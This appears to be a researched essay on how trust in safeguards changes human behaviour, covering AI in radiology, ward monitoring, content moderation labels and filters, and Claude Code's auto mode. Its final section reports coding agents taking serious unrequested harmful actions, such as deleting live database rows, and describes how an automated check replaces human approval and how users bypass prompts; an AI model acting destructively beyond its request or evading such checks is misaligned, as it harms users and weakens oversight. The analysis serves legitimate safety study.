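The readers' eye movements changed little when they had the AI. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations a second with the AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These drops of about 6% and 4% are much smaller than the drop in detection. Unless the averages hide a bigger change around the tumour, many readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless. A camera that checks whether someone is looking, like the ones in some cars, wouldn't detect that mistake.

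In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology trainees who changed a rating after seeing the AI's output said they had noticed something they had overlooked, while others said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. Seeing an AI's output can therefore lead some people to look again and others to think they don't need to.

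False alarms didn't mislead the screening readers in the same way. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy scans that the AI had marked when they used the AI, up from 21% without it. One healthy scan had three marks with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers flagged it when they worked alone, but only two with the AI. The readers may have taken the low scores as a sign that nothing was wrong.

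The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors, so 39% isn't an estimate for ordinary screening. An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that radiologists using AI detected breast cancer more accurately, and spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Looking less at unmarked areas could explain both studies' results, because it saves effort when the AI has marked the cancer but risks missing a cancer that the AI hasn't marked.

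### Training and loss of skill

Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not be enough to prevent these mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. One group received a language model's ordinary advice on six invented cases, and the other received advice with serious errors in three of them. The doctors given the flawed advice reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

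People also follow bad advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice but attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Doctors can also rely on software too little. In a trial with 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some doctors had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test this.

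Clinicians may also get worse at working without AI. Researchers studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four endoscopy centres in Poland, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The AI was off during all of these procedures, so the fall in adenoma detection wasn't caused by doctors failing to check its work. They may have lost some skill or got used to having help. The patients may also have been different. If doctors tended to use AI for the people most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but Sánchez still lists a change in the mix of patients as a possible explanation.

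Most research on AI in medicine can't show how much clinicians rely on it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 86% reported some benefit. Only 57 measured trust, and of those, 17 observed what clinicians did and six measured whether their trust matched the software's accuracy. The evidence that wrong advice weakens clinicians' checking is fairly consistent, but it comes mainly from experiments in which the software makes far more errors than usual. The evidence of benefit is stronger but shows little about how clinicians perform when the software fails.

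### Would sicker patients stay on the ward?

On an ordinary hospital ward, nurses may measure a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen only every four to eight hours. Wearable monitors measure these continuously. If staff trusted the monitors too much, they might accept sicker patients onto the ward, or wait too long to send a deteriorating patient to intensive care.

Nurses at a Dutch teaching hospital worried about such delays when it introduced wrist monitors on a surgical ward and an internal medicine ward in 2018. *The Effect of Continuous Versus Periodic Vital Sign Monitoring on Disease Severity* (Eddahchouri, Peelen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they were right by comparing how ill patients with unplanned transfers to intensive or medium care were in the year before the monitors were introduced and the year after. It used standard scores such as APACHE II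 and SOFA, where higher numbers mean more severe illness.

| Measure | If staff waited too long | If monitors caught decline earlier | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours from first alarming reading to transfer | More | Fewer | 8.8 → 11.9 |
| Severity at transfer, APACHE II | Higher | Lower | 17 → 16 |
| Severity at transfer, SOFA | Higher | Lower | 3 → 4 |
| Deaths in intensive or medium care | Larger share | Smaller share | 13% → 19% |

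None of these differences was statistically significant, and they don't all point the same way. The study gives no good evidence that staff waited too long, but it can't rule out a moderate delay, because the severity comparison included only 56 transfers from the second year and the death rates are based on 11 deaths before and 10 after.

Unplanned transfers fell from 93 to 59. Eddahchouri and colleagues suggest that continuous monitoring let doctors treat more patients on the ward. If so, some patients who would once have gone to intensive care stayed on the monitored ward. This is an induced shift if staff kept them there because they trusted the monitoring. The hospital may have wanted that outcome, provided those patients recovered. To find out whether they did, researchers would need to follow the patients who stayed, including any who died or had a cardiac arrest on the ward.

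The change in who was transferred also makes the severity scores harder to interpret. If doctors treated the milder cases on the ward, the patients they still transferred should have been sicker on average, even if nobody waited too long. Unchanged scores could mean that nothing changed, or that earlier transfers cancelled out this effect.

Severity at transfer also cannot show whether sicker people were arriving on the ward in the first place. If they were, the records of everyone admitted would show more chronic illness or worse readings on the first day. A rise in both on monitored wards, but not on similar wards without monitors, would be strong evidence of a shift toward sicker patients.

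### A comparison that removed the choice

*Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards* (Rowland, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared wards that monitored vital signs continuously with wards that checked them periodically. The study included 7,971 medical patients at a US hospital in 2018 and 2019, of whom 1,450 had continuous monitoring. The researchers matched patients on age, chronic illness, date of admission and other characteristics. In the matched groups, the odds of going to intensive care or dying in hospital were 2.79 times higher with periodic checks.

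Even before matching, the median chronic illness score was 3 in both groups, so the monitored wards weren't getting patients with more chronic illness. But staff had little opportunity to send them there, because a patient's ward depended on which beds were free, regardless of how ill the patient was. This made the comparison of monitoring fairer, but it also removed the choice through which trust in the monitors could have led staff to put sicker patients on those wards.

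Patients with continuous monitoring had a median early warning score of 2 during their stay, compared with 1 for the others. Hospitals calculate this score from vital signs, and a higher score means greater danger. The difference may not mean that the monitored patients were sicker, because a continuous monitor also catches brief abnormalities that a nurse would miss, so the same patient could score higher just by wearing one. To detect a shift toward sicker patients, a hospital needs a measure of illness that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as test results from before the patient reached the ward.

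The main result is similarly ambiguous. Nearly all of the difference came from transfers to intensive care. Staff transferred 1.9% of patients with continuous monitoring, compared with 5.7% of the others. Rowland and colleagues think staff noticed problems sooner and treated them before they became severe. Staff who trusted the monitors might also have kept patients on the ward whom they would otherwise have transferred. Comparing deaths would help to distinguish these explanations, but there were only 5 among patients with continuous monitoring and 17 among the others, too few to show a clear difference.

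Part of the benefit may also come from how the researchers formed the groups. They counted patients as continuously monitored only if they had at least 12 hours of monitoring, so someone who went to intensive care after six hours couldn't be in that group. The other group apparently had no such minimum. The researchers also couldn't match patients by the illness that brought them to hospital.

van Loon, van Zaane and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Invasive Continuous Respiratory Monitoring on General Hospital Wards*, reviewed six studies of whether continuous monitoring helps patients and found the results inconclusive. Two were randomised trials, and neither found a significant benefit. The studies mostly counted intensive care admissions and serious adverse events. These outcomes measure how patients fared, but not whether staff had begun to accept sicker ones.

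### Who gets the next scan

Software can also change which patients get another test. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, studied this with chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, which doctors can miss when the collapse is small. They expected emergency doctors to order fewer CT scans with AI. In an online survey, 231 doctors in Türkiye judged 20 X-rays, first alone and then with the AI's marks, and said whether they would order a CT.

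The share of cases in which doctors wanted a CT rose from 8.1% to 26.7% after they saw the AI's results. It rose by 31.6 percentage points among patients with a collapsed lung and by 5.7 among the others, so 76% of the requests were for patients with a collapsed lung, up from 56%. Doctors had first answered "no" in 339 judgements of small collapses, but wanted a CT in 211 of these after seeing the AI's mark. The software led doctors to check more, the opposite of what happened with the missed cancers.

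The size of the increase is doubtful because the two questions didn't match. A doctor who first said the lung had collapsed counted as not wanting a CT, even if they would have ordered one to confirm it. About 30% of the answer pairs contradicted each other. Without those pairs, the overall increase was only 5.1 points, and the increase among patients without a collapsed lung almost disappeared.

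That last group matters most for real hospitals, where far fewer patients have a collapsed lung than the half who did in the survey. Suppose that only 10 out of 1,000 patients have one. If scans increased as they did in the full survey, the AI would lead to about 3 extra scans for those 10 patients and 56 for the other 990. With the contradictory answers removed, the other 990 would get only about 3 extra. The survey also used only X-rays that the AI had read correctly, so it can't show whether doctors would skip a CT when the AI misses a collapse.

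### Deliberate routing in breast screening

In all of these studies, any change in the mix of cases came from clinicians' own decisions, but a hospital can also use software to sort cases on purpose. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, is the best test of this. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes how one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas.

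Having one radiologist instead of two read the scans that score below 10 saves work, because most scans do, but it also changes the mix of scans each radiologist sees. The scans with one reader contain very few cancers, and the reader knows that the AI considers them low-risk. If that reader becomes less careful, no second radiologist will be there to catch a mistake. The scans with two readers contain most of the cancers, which may make those readers more alert or more likely to see cancer where there is none.

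In Norwegian screening data, the version of the software that MASAI used gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. But only 45% of *interval cancers*, which come to light between screening rounds, had scored 10 on the earlier scan. The other 55% would have gone to a single reader. Many of them may not have been visible yet, but finding any that were would have depended on the reader with the most reason to relax.

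MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results, and Sánchez gives the earlier figures for detection and workload:

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
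| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% fewer scans to read. The trial mainly aimed to show that interval cancers wouldn't rise by more than 20%. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). This meets the target but doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

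Interval cancers are a good test because they include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Researchers could instead have multiplied the software's accuracy on old scans by radiologists' accuracy on an ordinary mix of scans, but that would have assumed that radiologists read a scan with a low risk score as carefully as any other. The simulated car showed how such a calculation can go wrong when the mix changes. In MASAI, radiologists read the mix that the software had created, and they knew how it had sorted the scans. If the single readers had relaxed enough to miss many more cancers, interval cancers should have risen in the AI group.

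The result doesn't prove that the radiologists stayed alert, because the software's marks may have helped them find more cancers than any loss of attention caused them to miss. The trial also recruited for less than two years, and radiologists might relax more after a decade of good results. It covered one national programme and one AI system, and it didn't measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

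Upgrading the software would change the mix of cases again. In the Norwegian data, a newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, which would halve the share left to a single reader, from 12.9% to 6.5%. The sorting would be better, but single readers would see cancer even more rarely than they did in the trial. The share of interval cancers that scored 10 hardly changed, so more than half of those would still go to one reader.

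## How do filters and labels change what people post, believe and report?

Online moderation (removing, hiding or labelling posts that break a platform's rules) can change the number of bad posts as well as how closely people check them. By contrast, a radiologist who trusts a low risk score may read a scan less carefully, but the score doesn't change how many women have cancer. On a platform, readers may find a post more believable because it has no warning. People who post may behave better to avoid having posts deleted, or reword a threat so that the software misses it. Volunteer moderators and users who report abuse, who act as a backup to the software, may do less because it is already at work, or use the time it saves to look harder.

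### Why a missing warning makes a headline more credible

Suppose a platform puts warnings on headlines that fact-checkers have found to be false. If a headline has no warning, fact-checkers may have found it true or may never have checked it. Readers can't tell which, but the missing warning is still some evidence that the headline is true, so it can make them believe the headline more. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) gave this rise in belief its name.

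For example, a reader sees 100 headlines, expects 50 of them to be true, and thinks the platform tags half of the false ones. That leaves 75 headlines without a warning, of which 50 are true, so the reader's belief in an untagged headline should rise from 50% to 67%. If fact-checkers make no mistakes, the general rule is

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{no warning}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

where $p$ is the reader's belief before looking for a warning and $q$ is the share of false headlines that the reader thinks get one. If the reader thinks the platform tags only a tenth of them, belief rises from 50% to just 53%.

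In Pennycook and colleagues' own model, which also allows for mistakes by fact-checkers, a warning again lowers belief in a headline and a missing warning raises it. In the model, the platform can remove the second effect by also marking the headlines that it has checked and found true. An unmarked headline must then be an unchecked one, so the missing warning no longer makes it more believable.

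### Two experiments with headlines

The researchers first asked 5,271 Americans, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw no warnings. For the others, half of the false headlines carried Facebook's notice at the time, which said that fact-checkers disputed the story.

Without any warnings, participants gave false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. With warnings, the average fell to 0.187 for tagged false headlines and rose to 0.229 for untagged ones. The average for true headlines rose from 0.530 to 0.542. Across all untagged headlines, the rise was about a third as large as the drop for tagged ones. Both effects were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the notice or didn't understand it. The warnings did not backfire among partisans, and they reduced belief most in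 headlines that suited the participant's own politics.

In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. This time the warning was the word "FALSE" in red across the picture, and it appeared on three quarters of the false headlines. A third group saw those warnings and also the word "TRUE" on three quarters of the true headlines.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
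|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

With only "FALSE" stamps, people became more willing to share unstamped false headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. The model predicts that the effect will disappear but not reverse, and the researchers take the reversal as a sign that people consider more than accuracy when deciding what to share. The participants' explanations do fit the model. With only "FALSE" stamps, 38% thought that someone had verified the unstamped headlines, even though the instructions said that unchecked ones would also have no stamp. With both stamps, 16% thought so.

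Marking some true headlines with a stamp made people less willing to share true headlines without one. This hardly mattered in the experiment because most true headlines had a stamp, but on a real platform, fact-checkers would reach few of them. If only a tenth of true headlines had a stamp and people responded as they did in the experiment, sharing of true headlines would fall from 40.9% to about 36%.

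### Labels on AI images

Labels that say an image is AI-generated raise a similar problem. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 invented posts, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. One group saw an "AI-generated" label on three of the six AI images, a second group saw a "Misleading" label instead, and a control group saw no labels. Everyone rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

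The two labels reduced the perceived authenticity of AI images by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations, so their wording made almost no difference. The perceived authenticity of unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth of the size of the reduction.

Much of that gain may have been people believing real photographs more readily, which is a benefit. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief rose by 0.024 for real photographs and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and the second increase was not statistically significant. The study was too small to establish that the two increases differ, but the average of a fifth may overstate the harm.

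In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Participants judged 24 posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. The posts included real photographs with false captions, a common form of misinformation that the German experiment left out. The researchers wanted to know whether labels make people think harder about every post or only about labelled ones, or whether people simply take a label as a sign that a claim is false.

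The results fit the last of these. Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, but only slightly. Participants rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it was not. Labels also made people doubt true claims with AI images, and made them more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, which had no label. Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

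An AI label shows how an image was made, not whether the claim beside it is true, so readers who treat it as a fact-check are mistaken. The side effect on unlabelled items may not occur everywhere, though. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier study by Altay and Gilardi, which tested AI labels on text headlines, found no such effect.

### How many items does a label have to reach?

Labels lower belief in the items they reach and may raise it in the ones they miss, so their overall effect depends on coverage. Let $c$ be the share of target items that get a label, $d$ the drop in belief for each of them, and $r$ the side effect on each unlabelled item as a fraction of $d$. The change in average belief across all target items is

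$$-c\,d + (1-c)\,r\,d$$

which is zero when

$$c = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

If the side effect is a fifth of the direct effect, as in the German experiment, labels have to reach more than a sixth of the target items to lower average belief in them. If it is a third, they have to reach more than a quarter. Pennycook and colleagues put the threshold at one third of false headlines. Their ratio of one third implies a threshold of a quarter, but the sharing figures for false headlines give 32%, which is close to theirs.

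These thresholds are imprecise. If we treat only the side effect in the German experiment as uncertain, its confidence interval puts the break-even point anywhere from about 5% to 27%. If we use the smaller gain for unlabelled AI images alone, the break-even point is about 11%.

The choice of target matters even more. If the aim is to reduce belief in AI fakes, coverage is the share of fakes that get a label. If the aim is to reduce belief in all false posts, real photographs with false captions also count as misses. If AI images made up a tenth of false posts, a platform that labelled them all would still cover only a tenth of its misinformation, which is below one sixth. Average belief in misinformation would then rise if the side effect were equally strong for all the other false posts.

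Measures of coverage should also include views, because a label does little good if it arrives after most people have seen the post. According to a leaked 2017 Facebook email cited by Pennycook and colleagues, the company took over three days to add a warning after fact-checkers had disputed a story. Until then, the story circulated without a warning alongside others that had one.

### What if readers know that coverage is low?

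The break-even assumes the side effect is equally strong at every level of coverage. But if the reasoning behind implied truth is right, the effect should shrink as coverage falls, because readers can infer little from a missing warning when warnings are rare.

None of these experiments tested low coverage. Labels reached half of the target items in the German study and in the first headline experiment, and three quarters in the second. The side effect was about a third as large as the direct effect in both headline experiments. This is weak evidence that the ratio stays constant as coverage changes, because the warnings and questions also differed. Predicting what happens when a platform labels 5% of false posts would require extrapolating far beyond these data.

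The answer could be quite different there. Suppose the side effect is a fifth of the direct effect at 50% coverage and shrinks in proportion to coverage. At 10% coverage it would be a twenty-fifth of the direct effect, and the labels would still lower average belief. They would do so at any level of coverage, so there would be no break-even point.

What matters most in the model is whether readers overestimate coverage. If fact-checkers make no mistakes and a warning removes all belief, labelling raises average belief in false headlines only when

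$$c < q(1-p)$$

If a reader gives each headline a 50% chance of being true and thinks the platform tags half of the false ones, labels will raise the reader's average belief in false headlines when the platform actually tags fewer than a quarter of them. If it tags only 10%, that average rises from 50% to 60%. If the reader knew that only 10% were tagged, it would instead fall to about 47%.

Real readers don't follow this formula closely, and the warnings in the first headline experiment reduced belief by only about 15%. Still, an easy precaution based on the model is to tell people how much the platform checks. The second headline experiment told people that fact-checkers had covered 75% of the headlines, and the side effect still appeared, as the model predicts when coverage is high. We don't know whether truthfully telling people that only 5% had been checked would make the effect disappear.

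People who want to deceive can also exploit readers' trust in labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues explain that platforms recognise some AI images by data attached to the file, and that taking a screenshot removes this data. The more readers trust labels, the more a deceiver gains by avoiding one, because readers are more likely to believe that an unlabelled image is real.

### What people do after a deletion

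Moderation may also reduce the number of bad posts. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examined this with 412 million Facebook comments by adults in the US. Software scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. If the score passed one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. If it passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned the person who wrote it.

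The researchers compared comments that scored just above a threshold with comments that scored just below it. These comments were nearly alike, but Facebook was more likely to delete the ones above. It didn't delete all of those, and it deleted some lower-scoring comments for other reasons, such as a user's report. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For instance, if the chance of deletion rose by 50 percentage points and later rule-breaking fell by 0.06 comments per person, one deletion would reduce later rule-breaking by 0.12 comments.

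In the week after a deletion, people with no recent violations wrote 4.6 fewer comments than those just below the threshold, who averaged 13. Facebook hid or deleted 0.12 fewer of their later comments, against an average of 0.23. Commenting therefore fell by about a third and detected rule-breaking by about half, so the remaining comments also broke the rules less often. Over four weeks, the effect on commenting was no longer clear, but the reduction in rule-breaking remained. Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, showed a similar reduction.

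Deletion changed other people's behaviour too. In threads with no more than 20 comments so far, it prevented 0.95 later interventions, compared with an average of 1.5 just below the threshold. Leaving out the original author's comments hardly changed this figure. Facebook gave other users no sign that it had deleted anything, so they can't have been reacting to the punishment. Deletion probably worked by removing a threat that would have provoked them. In longer threads, it had no clear effect.

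This is the reverse of what happens when a driver grows bolder. The filter's deletions reduce the number of harmful comments it later receives, so a test on a fixed set of comments would understate its value. The cause also differs, because people whose comments Facebook deletes aren't relying on the filter, and most would probably prefer it not to work.

Hiding comments had no significant effect on later behaviour. Hedlund's first condition for risk compensation, that people notice the measure, may also apply to deterrence, since a person who gets a warning has more reason to change than one whose comment has only become harder to find. But hiding also happened at a lower score, where the comments were milder, so any difference between the effects of hiding and deleting may partly reflect the severity of the comments.

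The study's main weakness is that it measured later rule-breaking by what Facebook hid or deleted. Someone who learned to word a threat so that Facebook missed it would count as reformed. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which moderation encouraged coded language and bans moved harmful behaviour elsewhere instead of ending it. The lasting fall in rule-breaking on Facebook is good evidence of deterrence, but some of it may be evasion.

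### Guidance before posting

Reddit tested a feature called Post Guidance, which checks a draft against rules written by a community's volunteer moderators before the user submits it. If the draft breaks a rule, the feature shows a message or blocks the post until the user fixes it. A question-and-answer community might require every title to end with a question mark. For *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2025), Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues randomly gave the feature to about half of 97,616 users in 33 communities and followed each user for 28 days.

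Users with the feature started 5.7% fewer posts and submitted 13% fewer. Reddit's automatic filter, AutoModerator, removed 35% fewer of their contributions, and other users reported their posts 9.4% less often. Yet the number of posts that stayed up rose by 5.8%. Many people evidently fixed or abandoned posts that would have broken the rules.

Removals by human moderators were 2.7% higher with the feature, which was not a significant difference. Among people who submitted at least one post, removals were 17.7% higher. The researchers suggest that some users learned from the feature's messages how to get a bad post past AutoModerator, which often uses similar rules. For example, a user whose post is blocked for containing a forbidden word learns which word to avoid.

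Two less worrying explanations are possible. AutoModerator had removed fewer posts, so more were left for people to judge. Also, the 17.7% comes from comparing groups that were no longer random, because guidance had led some users to submit nothing. Those who still posted may have been more determined to post something their community didn't want. Either way, AutoModerator received fewer bad posts, but the rest were probably harder for it to catch, much as happened with the simulated car's safety monitor when the driving improved.

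People may also accept a correction from software more easily than one from a person. Zhou and colleagues studied 11.8 million removal messages on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Users were more likely to keep posting within the rules, and less likely to sharply reduce their posting, after a message from a bot than after one from a human moderator. But cases were not randomly assigned to bots and moderators. If bots mostly handle simple matters such as a missing tag, and people handle abuse, the users who heard from bots had easier mistakes to correct. The researchers also identified bots by words such as "bot" or "auto" in their usernames, which will have misclassified some accounts.

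### Do moderators leave it to the bots?

*Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation*, a study of Reddit, found that volunteer moderators did 20.9% more policing after their communities adopted bots, particularly of rules that call for judgement. They also stayed in the role longer, and in larger communities they gave more explanations and suggestions. Automation bias would lead one to expect the opposite, with volunteers doing less once a bot is in place.

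One reason may be that bots take over dull work with clear answers, which leaves people time for the cases that software handles badly. The screening radiologists who missed more cancers with AI had no such division of labour, because they and the software were looking for the same thing in the same scans.

More policing doesn't necessarily make moderators a better backup, though. They could remove more rude comments while no longer checking for the spam they expect the bot to catch. The 20.9% figure doesn't include the bad posts they overlooked, which the backup's catch rate depends on. To measure that rate, researchers would have to sample posts that the bot let through, or would have let through before it arrived, and compare how many of the bad ones moderators removed in each period.

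### Would people report less?

Platforms also depend on users to report abuse that filters miss. If people stop reporting because they expect software to catch it, platforms lose a backup and one of their main ways of learning about the filters' mistakes.

No experiment seems to have directly tested whether trust in a filter makes people report less abuse. *Do You Care Who Flagged This Post?* comes closest. In a two-day simulation of a social media site, participants saw harassing comments that other users, an AI system or an unnamed source had apparently flagged. The researchers then tested whether the apparent source affected participants' flagging of later harassment that no one had dealt with. The study didn't vary how much abuse participants expected software to catch, so it can't show how far reporting would fall as trust in a filter grows.

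Readers in the Reddit trial reported fewer of the posts that had gone through the new check, probably because those posts were better. The trial randomised the people writing posts, and posts from both groups appeared side by side in the same communities, so readers had no obvious way to tell which ones had been checked. The drop in reports therefore isn't evidence of complacency either.

Interviews give some idea of why people report content. For *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), Zhang, Montague and Jhaver spoke to 25 people who had recently flagged content, most of them from marginalised groups. Many flagged because they hoped others would too, which would keep the site clean for everyone. Some followed their conscience, and some were helping a friend who had asked for support.

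A better filter could affect these motives differently. A person who flags as a matter of conscience may keep flagging whatever the software does. But one participant thought platforms turn to users because no team could moderate so much material, and anyone who shares that view has less reason to flag once software can check everything. Two participants flagged posts even though they were confident that software alone decides what happens to them, but that belief is not quite the same as expecting software to find the abuse without a report.

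The interviews can't show how often people stop flagging because they trust the filter, since the researchers recruited only people who still flag. Several of those people complained that platforms ignored their reports. A fall in reports could therefore mean that users trust the filter, that they have given up on the platform, or that there is less abuse to report. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by showing all participants the same abusive comments and varying only what they are told about the filter.

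## What do people hand to an AI assistant when a safeguard is in place?

Trust in a safeguard could change both what people give an AI assistant and how closely they watch it. The best evidence on how closely people watch comes from coding agents, which write software, run commands and change files for a programmer. There is much less evidence on whether people hand over riskier work. The same question arises when someone in a personal crisis turns to a chatbot, but there it is harder to tell whether people trust the safeguard or just the chatbot.

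### An automated check in place of prompts

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, an automated check reviews actions in the user's place, letting safe ones through and blocking risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

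Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the first version, still advised people to use the mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can't do much damage. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans, except for users who had already chosen another mode. Newer versions of Claude Code also start in auto mode on other plans, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

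One reason for the change was that users accepted 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. People evidently do push back when the question interests them, although they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous.

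Many users had also found ways to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. For these people, auto mode may add a check they didn't have before.

### What people and the check each caught

To compare the check with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. They also gave the same commands to the automated check. Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

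| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check stopped 89%.

The second row shows how often people catch what a safeguard misses, which researchers rarely measure. People stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. They stopped nearly 15% of the commands that the check also blocked, so the ones that got past the check seem to have been harder for people as well. Using the overall 13.6% as the backup's catch rate in the harm formula would make the backup look more than twice as good as it was.

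Even 5% may be an overestimate for someone using auto mode. The testers had no automated check to rely on, and a person who knows a check has already approved a command may read it less carefully. In ordinary use of auto mode, the person sees no prompt for an approved command and can catch a mistake only by watching the agent or looking at its work afterwards.

In the table, 910 dangerous commands got through with manual approval, compared with 116 with the check alone. Riskier behaviour would have to raise the number of dangerous commands about 7.8-fold (910/116) to cancel that benefit. In the invented example of a trusted safeguard, more hazards and a harder mix together raised the number of misses only 3.4-fold.

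But the 7.8-fold margin applies only if the number of dangerous tasks changes and nothing else does. Suppose people gave the agent twice as many dangerous tasks, the new ones were hard enough to double the check's miss rate to 22%, and each failure did twice as much damage. Harm would rise eightfold, just over the limit, even though none of the three changes looks dramatic by itself.

The margin also depends on what people would have done without the safeguard. The break-even point is a ninefold rise for a programmer who used to skip every check, but a 4.5-fold rise for one who would have read carefully enough to stop half of all dangerous commands.

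Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who saw it late may have differed in other ways. The testers may have come to trust the agent, like the driver who stops looking over their shoulder after weeks without a surprise, or they may just have been tired of clicking.

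### Testers and real users

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. People whose own files are at stake might read more carefully, and a programmer who knows a project well may recognise more easily that a command would wreck it. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, although not on what, and that may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a rough guide to how real users behave, though real users would have to do far better to match the check.

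Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It had a model grade how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

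These were real projects, but users had chosen their mode, because auto mode wasn't yet the default. Those who chose auto mode may have had more experience or safer work. The percentages also don't account for how often sessions in each mode get flagged. If Anthropic's systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 6.3 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 7.2 with auto mode. Nothing suggests that the flagging rates differ this much, but without them the comparison can't show which mode leads to more harm overall.

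Leaving out harm that the user asked for makes sense when judging the agent, but it removes some of the evidence about what people delegate. A programmer who trusts the check might tell the agent to clean up a live database, a job they used to do by hand. If they explicitly ask for a deletion that turns out to be a mistake, the harm doesn't count in either percentage.

### Do people delegate riskier work?

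Anthropic intended auto mode to change what people delegate. The launch announcement explained that under manual approval, a user couldn't start a large task and walk away. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Much of that increase comes from removing approval prompts, since the same task has longer stretches between questions when there are fewer of them.

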